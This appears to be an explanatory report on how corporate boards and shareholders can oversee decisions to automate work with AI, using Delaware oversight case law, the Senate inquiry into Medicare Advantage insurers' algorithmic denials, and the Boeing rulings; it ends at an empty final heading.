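# Corporate boards and shareholders as overseers of AI automation decisions

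## Who decides to automate, and what boards and shareholders can do about it

Corporate governance is the set of rules and habits by which shareholders, directors and managers divide power over a company. In a listed company, whose shares the public can buy on a stock exchange, shareholders elect the board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and supervises the managers. The managers run the business, which now includes choosing which tasks to leave with employees and which to hand to artificial intelligence (AI).

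Some of those choices are reckless automation, in which a company hands work or decisions to AI without adequate safeguards against foreseeable harm, whoever bears the harm. Directors and shareholders have some power to restrain managers from this. But they also benefit financially from lower costs, which can lead them to press for more automation, and sooner.

### Who runs a listed company

Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their boards wherever they do business. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* places a company's business and affairs under the management or direction of its board. The board of a large company mainly directs, because its members meet a handful of times a year and leave nearly everything else to executives. According to Open Casebook, an online law textbook, shareholders have no right to manage daily operations,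 and every US state has an equivalent rule. Some major transactions need shareholders' consent, as Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way* explains, but a company can buy software and shrink a department without asking them.

Directors who hold this power owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. The Delaware practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) lists the corporation and its stockholders as the beneficiaries. Directors must keep the company within the law, but they owe no fiduciary duty to its customers, its employees, or people who claim on its insurance policies. Fund managers, who vote a large part of the shares in big companies, owe a similar duty to the clients whose money they invest.

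A chief executive can also chair the board that supervises them. Stephen Hemsley became chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, a US health insurer, in May 2025 and also chairs its board. In the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), a document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, the lead independent director attributes the combined role to extraordinary circumstances and writes that the board does not intend to continue it indefinitely. A shareholder proposed that any future chair be independent of management, but the board recommended voting against the proposal.

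### One decision on its way to the board

A hypothetical insurer wants to replace some of its claims reviewers with an AI system. AI use is common among health insurers. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* cites a 2024–25 survey by state regulators in which 84% of health insurers used AI for sensitive processes such as fraud detection and prior authorisation, the step at which an insurer decides whether to cover care before the patient receives it.

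*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, shows in unusual detail how such decisions start. The subcommittee's majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance arm), Humana and CVS. These are the three largest insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US public health plan for older people.

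The idea to automate usually begins in a business unit with a savings target. In April 2021 a vice president at CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, told her team that she had to find $19.5 million of savings for 2022 in the Medicare business by the middle of the following week. The largest saving on the team's list was to come from Post-Acute Analytics, a vendor's AI system for monitoring patients in nursing facilities. Automation can also follow from a staffing plan. In January 2019 CVS projected that requests for one type of prior authorisation would rise 16% in the division that handled Medicare Advantage, while the clinical review team would shrink 9%, from 242 people to 220.

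Next, a management committee reviews test results. In spring 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those it would set aside for staff. According to the minutes, early testing had led to faster handling and more denials, and the extra denials came from evidence against the request that the original reviewers had missed. Members worried about the cost of more manual review but tentatively approved the model. A director who saw only the time saved could not have told whether the tool had made reviewers more accurate or led them to refuse care that patients needed.

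Much of a decision to automate is made in choosing technical settings. In 2019 CVS tested a model for approving hospital and nursing-facility stays on almost half a million past Medicare Advantage requests. At the setting that maximised savings, the model approved 1.5% of requests that CVS staff thought the company should have denied, and the projected net saving was about $3.6 million. At the setting that maximised automatic approvals, the rate was 2.1% and the projected net loss was more than $400,000. The model could only approve requests, so the calculation did not count patients whom human reviewers wrongly refused. CVS told the Subcommittee that it did not use these models for admissions decisions during the period under investigation, which ended in 2022. It introduced one for skilled nursing facilities in May 2023.

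CVS first expected Post-Acute Analytics to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, and by November 2021 it forecast savings of $77.3 million from an expanded version. That is about $26 million a year, a large sum for the unit that proposed it. But a saving of that size would be only about 0.14% of the $19.0 billion in operating earnings that UnitedHealth Group reported for 2025. Finance staff normally fold such an item into a divisional total before the budget goes to directors.

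A board normally sees the totals and the strategy. UnitedHealth's directors and shareholders know that the company expects to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI and related technology in 2026, and that management hopes this will "dramatically reduce" operating costs. Directors also hear of major lawsuits, government inquiries, and job cuts large enough to make news, such as those planned at the German insurer Allianz's travel and assistance business (Claims Journal, *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs*, 2026). They do not normally see the threshold in the model, the change in denials during a pilot, or the targets for individual reviewers, which can matter more than the software. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind an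 algorithm that predicts how many days of care a patient will need. NaviHealth set a target for rehabilitation stays in 2023 to fall within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

Insurance regulators accept that boards oversee AI through reports from managers. NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, has issued a model bulletin under which insurers should keep a written AI programme. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's bulletin, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), places responsibility for the programme with senior managers who are "accountable to the board" or to one of its committees. It suggests internal committees of business, claims, compliance and legal staff, with rules on when to escalate a problem. Delaware's oversight duty requires directors to make a good-faith effort to have such reporting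 and to respond to its warnings. But the managers whose project is under review choose most of what goes into the reports.

Some boards have broadened their oversight. UnitedHealth's board created a Public Responsibility Committee, whose tasks include making sure the company considers how key decisions affect the people it serves, as well as financial performance. The committee's usefulness in overseeing AI will depend on whether using a claims model counts as a key decision.

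### The levers

Directors can reject a project, demand safeguards or replace the chief executive. Shareholders must act through the directors or bypass them. Investors use voting, private dialogue and public pressure to influence the companies they own, and they call this work stewardship.

| Lever | Who holds it | How it works | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Shareholders | They vote on the board's nominees at the annual meeting, or on rival candidates if an investor puts some forward | Yes, on who sits on the board; it settles nothing about a particular AI system |
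| Suing | Shareholders | They sue directors or officers on the company's behalf (a derivative suit), or sue over their own losses | Yes, once a court gives judgment or the parties settle |
| Proposing | Shareholders who meet the conditions of Rule 14a-8, the US rule that makes companies print qualifying proposals | They put a request to a vote of all shareholders | Usually not; most such votes are advisory |
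| Engaging | Mostly large investors | They talk in private with directors or managers | No |
| Setting pay | The board's compensation committee; shareholders vote on the outcome | The committee picks the goals that executives must meet to earn bonuses and shares | The committee's terms do; the shareholders' vote on US executive pay is advisory |
| Selling | Any shareholder | Heavy selling lowers the share price, which hurts executives who hold shares and makes new capital dearer | No |

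Shareholders' binding powers are too broad to target individual automation decisions. In June 2026, UnitedHealth's shareholders could vote on nine board nominees, executive pay, the auditor and the independent-chair proposal. No item on the ballot let them accept the $1.5 billion technology budget but reject one use of it.

A lawsuit can go into much more detail, but it usually comes after the damage and often concerns the investors' own losses. *CVS Renews Bid To Escape Investors' AI Use Suit* (Corso, 2026) reports on investors who accuse CVS of using AI to inflate its revenues. CVS replies that the investors have not shown that it used AI to deny requests. If the investors win, the money goes to them and not to patients who went without care.

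Nonbinding shareholder measures can still influence a company. *AI Governance at UnitedHealth Group Incorporated*, published by the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, describes a proposal that asked UnitedHealth to report on its use of AI and the board's role in overseeing it. The shareholder withdrew the proposal after the company agreed to publish a report on its guidelines, limits and complaints procedures. The agreement committed UnitedHealth to disclosure but did not change its use of AI. Private talks have led to changes in stock awards. After the 2025 annual meeting, independent directors of UnitedHealth joined discussions with 21 shareholders who held 51% of the shares. The board then adopted a policy against front-loaded stock awards and required Hemsley to hold the shares from his option grant for two more years.

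Executive pay and share prices can either restrain or encourage automation. UnitedHealth Group's *2026 Annual Meeting FAQs* (2026) reports that the company's compensation committee awarded executives none of their performance shares for 2023–2025 because results fell below the minimum. A committee could attach the same penalty to unsafe automation, but if it rewards lower operating costs instead, it gives managers a financial incentive to automate quickly. Investors who buy and sell on expected profit create a similar incentive. KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* reports that executives of nearly every major US health insurer told Wall Street analysts on calls that AI in coverage decisions would help the insurers save money.

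### Three kinds of reckless automation

Whether shareholders have any reason to use these powers depends on whom reckless automation harms. It may (a) harm the company itself, (b) benefit the company but harm others, or (c) benefit each company individually but leave all of them worse off once every company does it.

Suppose the insurer's new system saves $10 million in reviewers' pay but brings a 20% chance of an $80 million penalty for wrongful denials. The expected penalty is 0.2 × $80 million, or $16 million, so on average the company loses $6 million. In this case, which is of kind (a), shareholders should object to protect their own money, and that would also protect claimants. But shareholders rarely learn the chance or size of the penalty, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's savings may see no reason to estimate them.

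If the system makes the same wrongful denials but the claimants never sue and no regulator investigates, the expected penalty falls to zero and the company keeps the whole $10 million. This is kind (b), and the claimants' loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of a company's decision that falls on people outside the company. Shareholders who look only at returns should then favour the system. With an $80 million penalty, the dividing line between the two cases is a 12.5% chance of having to pay it, where the expected penalty equals the saving. At 5%, the company gains $6 million on average, although the harm to claimants is the same.

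An insurer can gain much more from a system that raises denials than from one that only cuts staff. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, CVS estimated in October 2022 that automating approvals of up to 174,000 initial reviews of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, while its 225,000 denials of such requests had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. The $2.5 billion is not a measure of harm, since some of those patients did not need the care and cheaper insurance benefits everyone who pays for it.

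Patients seldom appeal denials. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. People probably appeal the strongest cases, so we can't assume the other denials were wrong as often. But even a much lower error rate among those roughly 2.8 million denials would mean that many patients paid for care themselves or went without it. Gene Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of his care after UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation, and his estate now leads a class action against the company.

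In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, says AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Stacie Sutter, of a firm that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, agrees that this is technically true but says the software still selects which requests a clinician examines more closely. By her account, automating that selection can increase denials even when a human makes the final decision.

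Patients' lawyers can turn kind (b) into kind (a) by making the penalty more likely. The National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court in the Lokken case ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how naviHealth's algorithm works and on the company's oversight of AI, but refused the request for records of the financial benefits. According to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026), members of health plans run by Cigna, another large insurer, have asked a court to let them sue over automated denials as a class of 3 million, arguing that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. If they are right, a court that refuses the class also removes most of the insurer's financial reason for caution.

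A company can save money by replacing workers, but those workers are also other companies' customers. When every company cuts its payroll, sales can fall by more than costs. The main point of the competitive model behind this worry is that if only one company keeps its workers, it still loses sales and also gives up the savings.

For evidence about any of the levers, we need to consider which of these three kinds it concerns. For example, a lawsuit over a fall in the share price bears on kind (a), but we learn little from it about whether shareholders would give up a profit to spare claimants, or whether one company would hold back while its rivals automate.

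## What the law requires directors to oversee

Delaware courts treat careless directors far more leniently than disloyal ones. Shareholders can seldom win damages for carelessness and usually need evidence that the directors knew they were failing to do their job. A board that approved a bad AI project after a short presentation was probably careless at worst.

### Why careless directors seldom pay

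The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. They breach it only through gross negligence, which Zurn (2026) describes in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* as conduct akin to recklessness. Courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors decided in good faith and on an informed basis. While that presumption stands, a judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. In June 2026 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, dismissed a shareholder's claims against the directors of a biotech company that had abandoned plans to list its shares. As A&O Shearman explains in *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026), the shareholder's disagreement with the board was not enough to rebut the presumption.

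Directors sometimes lose lawsuits over their decisions. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had been grossly negligent when they approved its sale at a two-hour meeting without any written analysis of the price. The state legislature responded in 1986 with section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Large companies commonly have such a clause, which does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law. Since 2022 companies have been able to extend this protection to senior officers, though not in derivative suits.

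Mondaq's *The Board Director's Playbook* notes that section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and suitable reports. If the insurer's managers report that a vendor tested the claims model and found it accurate, directors can normally rely on that report. They would lose the protection if they had reason to think the test was worthless.

### From Caremark to McDonald's

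Directors can also do harm by failing to act on a problem nobody has told them about. The Court of Chancery addressed such failures in *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had agreed to pay about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement with the shareholders and wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a reporting system that brings such problems to them. He called a claim that directors breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on (quoted in Ervine, *Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

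Plaintiffs can bring two kinds of oversight claim. In a missing-system claim, they allege that directors made no real attempt to set up board-level reporting. In a red-flag claim, they allege that directors had reports, saw a warning and consciously ignored it. Both require bad faith, so the directors must have known that they were not doing their duty. A weak reporting system or a clumsy response to a warning is not enough.

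In Stone v. Ritter (2006), shareholders of the bank AmSouth sued after it paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their case but classed the oversight duty as part of the duty of loyalty. A director who breaches it can therefore owe damages personally, even if the company's charter limits directors' liability. But shareholders have to prove bad faith, which is harder than proving gross negligence.

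Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) gave shareholders stronger grounds to sue directors over poor oversight. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Meson, a corporate lawyer at an investment bank who has written about AI and the oversight duty, explains that Blue Bell's board had no committee or regular process for food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead for that reason, although the shareholders had not shown that directors ignored a specific warning. Boards can't let managers decide what to report to them about "mission-critical" risks, meaning those central to the company's business or its legal obligations.

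The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), which followed two crashes of 737 MAX aircraft that killed 346 people. According to Meson, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for safety and no regular safety reports, and it failed to act after the first crash. The court allowed the claim to proceed.

In 2023 the Court of Chancery held in a McDonald's case that officers also have a duty of oversight, each within their own area. It let shareholders' claims over workplace sexual harassment proceed against the company's former head of human resources, but later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem. The officers' duty matters for automation because officers make most of the decisions that boards see only as totals, if at all. Meson argues that to meet this duty, a general counsel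 who approves an AI vendor's contract must also supervise what the vendor does.

### Bad bets and broken laws

In a 2009 case, Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors over losses on subprime mortgages, citing a series of public warnings about the housing market. The court dismissed the oversight claim because the directors had taken a business risk, and a judge looking back could hardly tell whether they had weighed it badly or been unlucky.

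Directors are not free to break the law, even when doing so would be profitable. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive allegedly flouted mine-safety rules to cut costs, the court reasoned that nobody can be loyal to a company while knowingly making it seek profit through illegal acts.

Directors of the hypothetical insurer, whose claims model saves $10 million and risks an $80 million penalty, may therefore weigh the saving against the risk if they honestly believe the model is lawful. At a 5% chance of the penalty, they can choose the saving. If they know that the denials are illegal, they can't accept the risk for the saving, however unlikely the penalty is. But a derivative suit recovers the company's losses, so shareholders have little reason to sue if no regulator or patient ever makes the insurer pay.

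It is harder to say what directors must oversee when a risk is central to the business but no statute governs it. After a hack of the software company SolarWinds came to light in 2020, its shareholders sued the directors. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* points out that the court treated cybersecurity as mission-critical for online service providers, but the court still dismissed the case. The judge noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, although he could imagine an extreme hypothetical in which bad faith would lead to liability. The Harvard essay suggests that AI could create such a situation, given how much damage it might do. That seems optimistic, since it relies on an aside in a case that the shareholders lost.

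Most automation decisions are business decisions in this sense. Managers choose how many reviewers to replace, which vendor to use and how many wrong denials to tolerate, and usually no statute dictates these choices. The Court of Chancery held in McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024) that directors also don't have to protect shareholders' other investments from the company's decisions. So when automation harms outsiders but is profitable for the company, Delaware's fiduciary law gives directors little reason to stop it unless another law forbids it.

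### Teligent and Boeing

Teligent, a drug maker, went bankrupt, and the administrator of its bankruptcy plan sued former directors and officers for failing to oversee compliance with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. On 2 September 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026), the court allowed the claim that the board lacked an oversight system to proceed. On the facts alleged, the board had long had no committee responsible for FDA compliance and no protocol that required managers to report problems, and the court did not accept occasional updates at managers' discretion as a substitute. The court rejected the claim that directors had ignored red flags. Although FDA warning letters had reached the board at various points, reporting was so poor that directors may not have understood how serious the letters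 were.

The claims against Teligent's chief executive and chief scientific officer also survived, because FDA compliance was part of their jobs, but the claim against the chief financial officer did not. The company itself was suing, so nobody had to show, as most plaintiffs in these cases must, that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue.

Boeing had plenty of internal reporting by the time of its second oversight case. The first case ended in a settlement that brought the company $237.5 million and created a board committee on aerospace safety. On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets and had not put them back. Nobody inspected the work or recorded the removal. Three pension funds sued 25 current and former directors and officers.

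Zurn, who had also decided the 2021 case, dismissed the new one on 13 August 2026. The shareholders had filled 95 pages with reports that reached the board or its committees over three years, and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn thought many of them described business risks. The board knew that Boeing had come out of the pandemic with a "new and inexperienced workforce" and that suppliers' defects were creating repair work. Updates on these risks may show that a reporting system works. A company that replaces experienced claims reviewers with software runs a similar risk, and a court would probably treat reports about it the same way.

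Other reports gave directors too little information. Annual compliance reports mentioned letters of investigation from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, but the shareholders could not show that directors knew what the letters were about. The shareholders argued that some of the letters concerned missing records of removed parts, one of the failures behind the accident, but Zurn would not infer this from a document that prosecutors and Boeing drew up afterwards.

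Reports that Boeing employees sometimes wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete did not help the shareholders either, because managers were working on the problem. Directors learned from the 2023 compliance report that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had not yet brought meaningful improvement. The report also described new training and an analysis of causes, so Zurn saw no need for the board to step in. Other warnings, about unapproved parts or debris left in aircraft, had no link to the missing bolts.

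The shareholders also argued that the board had approved production targets Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn called the targets business decisions and noted that Boeing had delayed some planned increases when defects or regulators required it.

Lawyers differ on how much the ruling changes. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, takes the view in its title. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, presents the ruling as a restatement of existing limits; their firm represented Boeing and the defendants. Red-flag claims can still survive a motion to dismiss. According to Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026), the court refused to dismiss claims that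 certain leaders of eXp World Holdings, a property brokerage, had failed to respond to clear signs of sexual misconduct at work.

### Oversight claims about AI

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 14 May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, by lawyers at Akerman, made the same point about final decisions in June, and it appears still to have been true in early December. One earlier case comes close. A shareholder complained that a telecommunications company had failed to prevent its parent from pooling customer data to train AI. Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor Shareholder Does Not Show Presuit Demand Was Futile* (2024) reports that the court dismissed the complaint because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue would be pointless.

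The closest real parallel to a claim against the hypothetical insurer is a suit in federal court in Minnesota against UnitedHealth's directors and officers. The plaintiffs in *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), from the law firm Cohen Milstein, are a Swedish fund manager and Rhode Island's public pension fund. The firm lists the board's oversight of coverage decisions among the subjects of the case, and Webull's *UnitedHealth's Crisis Deepens* reports that the allegations include algorithmic denials of care. The complaint also covers Medicare billing, cybersecurity and insider share sales, so the court could decide much of it without addressing AI.

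Two later suits have less to do with automating work. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) describes a California suit claiming that the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent, ignored warnings about the unlawful use of creative works, images and voiceprints to train AI models. *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks* (Corso, 2026) reports on a Delaware suit over data centre spending by the software company Oracle. UnitedHealth and Alphabet are both Delaware companies, so a federal judge in another state may be the first to apply Delaware's oversight duty to AI.

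### Suing the insurer's directors

Suppose the hypothetical insurer has nine directors, its model wrongly denies thousands of claims, and a regulator imposes the full $80 million penalty. A shareholder wants the directors to repay the company.

The shareholder needs evidence before filing. Delaware courts do not order companies to hand over documents to help a plaintiff show that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue, and Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility* describes requests for books and records as the main way to get facts. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing that they have a credible basis to suspect. The penalty would probably provide that basis. But in March 2025 Delaware restricted the right mainly to formal records,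 such as the minutes of board and committee meetings and materials that directors received in connection with actions they took. A judge can order more if, for example, the company has no minutes, or if the shareholder shows a compelling need and clear evidence that specific further records are essential.

This is a serious obstacle in an AI case. Managers mostly keep the test results, threshold settings and emails about savings targets that would show how the model came to deny claims. The Senate subcommittee obtained such documents from real insurers, but a shareholder usually could not. The insurer could even argue that the list does not cover a presentation on AI if the board heard it but took no action.

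The shareholder must then show why the board should not control the lawsuit. In a case about General Motors, Glasscock (2015) explained that a derivative claim belongs to the company, so the directors decide whether to pursue it. A shareholder who has not asked them to sue must show, with specific facts about each director and each claim, that asking would be futile. Here that would normally mean showing that at least five of the nine directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The rule also protects officers. Even if the head of claims ignored obvious warnings, directors who face no real risk of liability themselves can decide not to sue.

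On the rulings so far, the outcome would probably depend on what the board's records contain.

| What the records show | Likely outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No regular board reports on whether claims handling complies with the law; managers chose what to mention | The claim could proceed | As at Blue Bell and Teligent, the board had no system for a central, regulated risk |
| Regular compliance reports, but none on the AI model | Probably dismissal | The directors tried to oversee claims handling and have wide discretion over how |
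| Rising denials and complaints, with managers' plans to correct the model | Probably dismissal | As in the second Boeing case, managers were dealing with a known risk |
| A regulator's finding that the model denies claims illegally, after which the board leaves it running to keep the savings | The claim would probably proceed | The directors consciously allowed illegal conduct |

AI makes it harder to prove what directors knew. Bongiorno and colleagues note that companies struggle to understand why a black-box AI system behaves as it does, which makes it harder to monitor the system and to diagnose what went wrong after an incident. If directors can't tell why denials are rising, a shareholder will struggle to show that they recognised a problem and ignored it.

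A lawsuit that clears these hurdles is likely to settle. Meta's leaders settled one day into a trial over Facebook's handling of user data, the first oversight case of this type to reach trial. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reports that they settled for $190 million. In the insurer's case, any settlement money would go to the company, and such money often comes from directors' liability insurance.

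Companies can also leave Delaware. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* reports that a judge disposed of three derivative suits after Tesla argued that its by-laws required them to be decided under Texas law. Texas lets a listed company bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set share of its stock. The company can set that threshold as high as 3%, which at a large company excludes nearly all shareholders.

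### When a statute changes the answer

Legislators can turn a business risk into a compliance duty. Since January 2025, a California law, SB 1120, has required that a licensed doctor or another qualified professional make any decision to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Before then, an insurer's choice between software and doctors was largely a business matter, within general rules on fair claims handling. Now, directors who received a report that software alone was making those denials would know that the company was breaking the law. If they let it continue to save money, their conduct would be close to that alleged at Massey.

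New York City requires independent bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. Directors can get a yes-or-no answer on whether the company has had the audit, which is much easier than judging whether a hiring model is good enough. Meson, who cites this rule among others, argues that the decision to deploy AI is enough to trigger the oversight duty, exposing directors to personal liability before anyone turns the tool on. The cases support only part of this. A board may well need a reporting system in place before AI starts to decide on credit, hiring or insurance. But directors owe damages only for bad faith, and a derivative suit can recover nothing unless the company has suffered a loss.

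Directors face less pressure when the law is unclear. Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, bought a cancer-test developer despite a European Commission order not to close the deal and a challenge from US regulators. The Commission fined Illumina about €432 million, and shareholders sued the directors for knowingly breaking the law. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit on 30 October 2026. By then, the EU's highest court had found that the Commission lacked jurisdiction. The directors had acted on the same understanding after taking extensive legal advice. The Delaware court called their choice "an exercise in business judgment in the face of uncertain regulatory risk".

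AI statutes often contain terms such as "high-risk" that courts have not yet interpreted. A board with honest legal advice that its system falls outside the definition could rely on the Illumina ruling. The California rule is clearer, but people could still disagree about how closely a doctor must examine a denial drafted by software.

### Section 172 in the UK

Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. They must also "have regard" to matters including the long-term consequences of a decision, employees' interests, relationships with customers and suppliers, and effects on the community and the environment. If a British insurer replaced claims reviewers with an AI model, its directors would therefore have to consider those reviewers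 and the customers whose claims the model handles. Delaware law has no such list for ordinary companies, but a company can choose to become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with wider ones.

Under the British list, these interests rank below shareholders' own. Directors can consider the reviewers, replace them anyway and still meet the duty if they honestly believe this is best for the company. Employees and customers can't enforce section 172, because directors owe the duty to the company. Shareholders can bring derivative claims but need a court's permission, and the losing side normally pays the winner's costs. In 2023 the environmental charity ClientEarth, which held 27 shares in the oil company Shell, asked the High Court for permission to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. The court refused, reasoning that directors must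 balance many considerations and that courts are badly placed to do so. It also ordered ClientEarth to pay Shell's costs.

British law is stricter on carelessness, at least as written. Section 174 requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and section 232 voids any provision that would exempt them from liability for negligence, so British companies can't adopt a charter clause like Delaware's. Large companies must also publish a yearly statement on how their directors considered the matters listed in section 172. Shareholders can question directors about that statement, even if few would risk a lawsuit.

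### Changed routines or more paperwork

Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) notes that no shareholder has ever won on a theory of total lack of oversight. The duty of oversight might still change what boards do. Zurn repeats an earlier judge's description of it as "a prod towards the greater exercise of care". Law firms study each ruling and advise directors how to respond. Even after Boeing's directors won, Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, advised boards to review their monitoring and reporting.

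The Boeing suit is the best example of one that changed a board's routines. Under the first settlement, Boeing committed to having at least three directors with relevant expertise and separated the roles of chair and chief executive. The new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed safety at every meeting. If the insurer's board reviewed its claims model in a similar way, managers would at least have to measure something about the model and explain the result to people outside the project.

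But Boeing's workers still sent out an aircraft with four bolts missing, and the company's records of oversight then helped to defeat the second suit. Nelles and colleagues stress the value of detailed records that show an engaged board, and Ervine adds that a well-documented process may persuade plaintiffs' lawyers not to sue. Some AI statutes create a similar incentive. Meson reports that Texas gives companies a defence if they follow a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency. Careful documentation can help a company under these rules even if the underlying problem continues. At Boeing, the false certifications continued while directors received regular reports on them.

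We can't tell from one company which view is right, because nobody knows how Boeing would have built aircraft without the reforms. The settlement did get safety information to a board that had previously received little. The later ruling requires much less of directors in how they use such information, so it matters a lot which information managers choose to send. The insurer's managers could report each quarter how many employees had completed AI training, or how many of the model's denials were overturned on appeal. A judge who followed the Boeing ruling would probably accept either figure as part of a working system, but only the appeals figure would give directors reason to suspect that the model was refusing care it should have approved.

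## How boards oversee AI in practice and what companies disclose

The second Boeing ruling protects directors who receive regular reports, even if they learn little from them. To stop a bad automation project, a board also needs measurements that would reveal the problem and at least one director who can interpret them.

### Where AI sits on a board

Boards divide their work among committees, small groups of directors who meet separately and report back. The full board can oversee AI itself, assign it to an existing committee or set up a new one. When companies assign AI to a committee, the most common choices are the audit committee, which oversees the accounts and often risk, and a technology committee.

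Wenger (2026), in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, compares how the boards of three large US companies oversee AI. Wenger works for Glass Lewis, one of the two main proxy advisers, firms that research ballot items and recommend votes to institutional investors. At Meta, the Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversees how the company develops and uses AI. At the bank Citigroup, the Technology Committee reviews information from managers about their policies on generative AI. At the arms maker Lockheed Martin, the full board is mainly responsible. Its audit committee looks at AI in finance and accounting, a second committee looks at AI in classified programmes, and a third looks at a plan that includes ethics training for AI developers.

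The hypothetical insurer could copy any of these arrangements and still miss a fault in its claims model. A technology committee would probably ask whether the software was secure, and an audit committee whether the savings were real. Neither would necessarily ask whether patients were losing care they were entitled to, so the board would have to explicitly assign someone to check.

Many directors know little about AI. In a McKinsey survey, 66% of directors said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, and nearly one in three said AI did not appear on their agendas, according to an Axios summary quoted by the copyright blogger Currier. *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* is the title and main finding of a Protiviti survey of 772 directors and executives worldwide. Even boards that discuss AI at every meeting may spend the time on new products and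 savings.

Some boards recruit an AI specialist. The other directors may then defer to that person, who might know how to build a model but not how to judge a medical claim. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), from ISS, the other main proxy adviser, treats reliance on a "lone expert" as a risk in itself.

Directors depend "almost entirely" on managers for facts about their own company, according to *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026). Bafus and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Fenwick, advise boards to settle what information they will receive, who will present it and how often. They say managers should keep a catalogue of the company's AI systems, name an owner for each, test them regularly and record how the systems reach decisions. Employees should also have a way to challenge the results. The lawyers suggest that directors could use AI tools themselves to analyse board papers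 or compare the company with its peers. These tools might help directors ask better questions, but they can't recover a test result that managers left out of the papers.

### What directors would need to see

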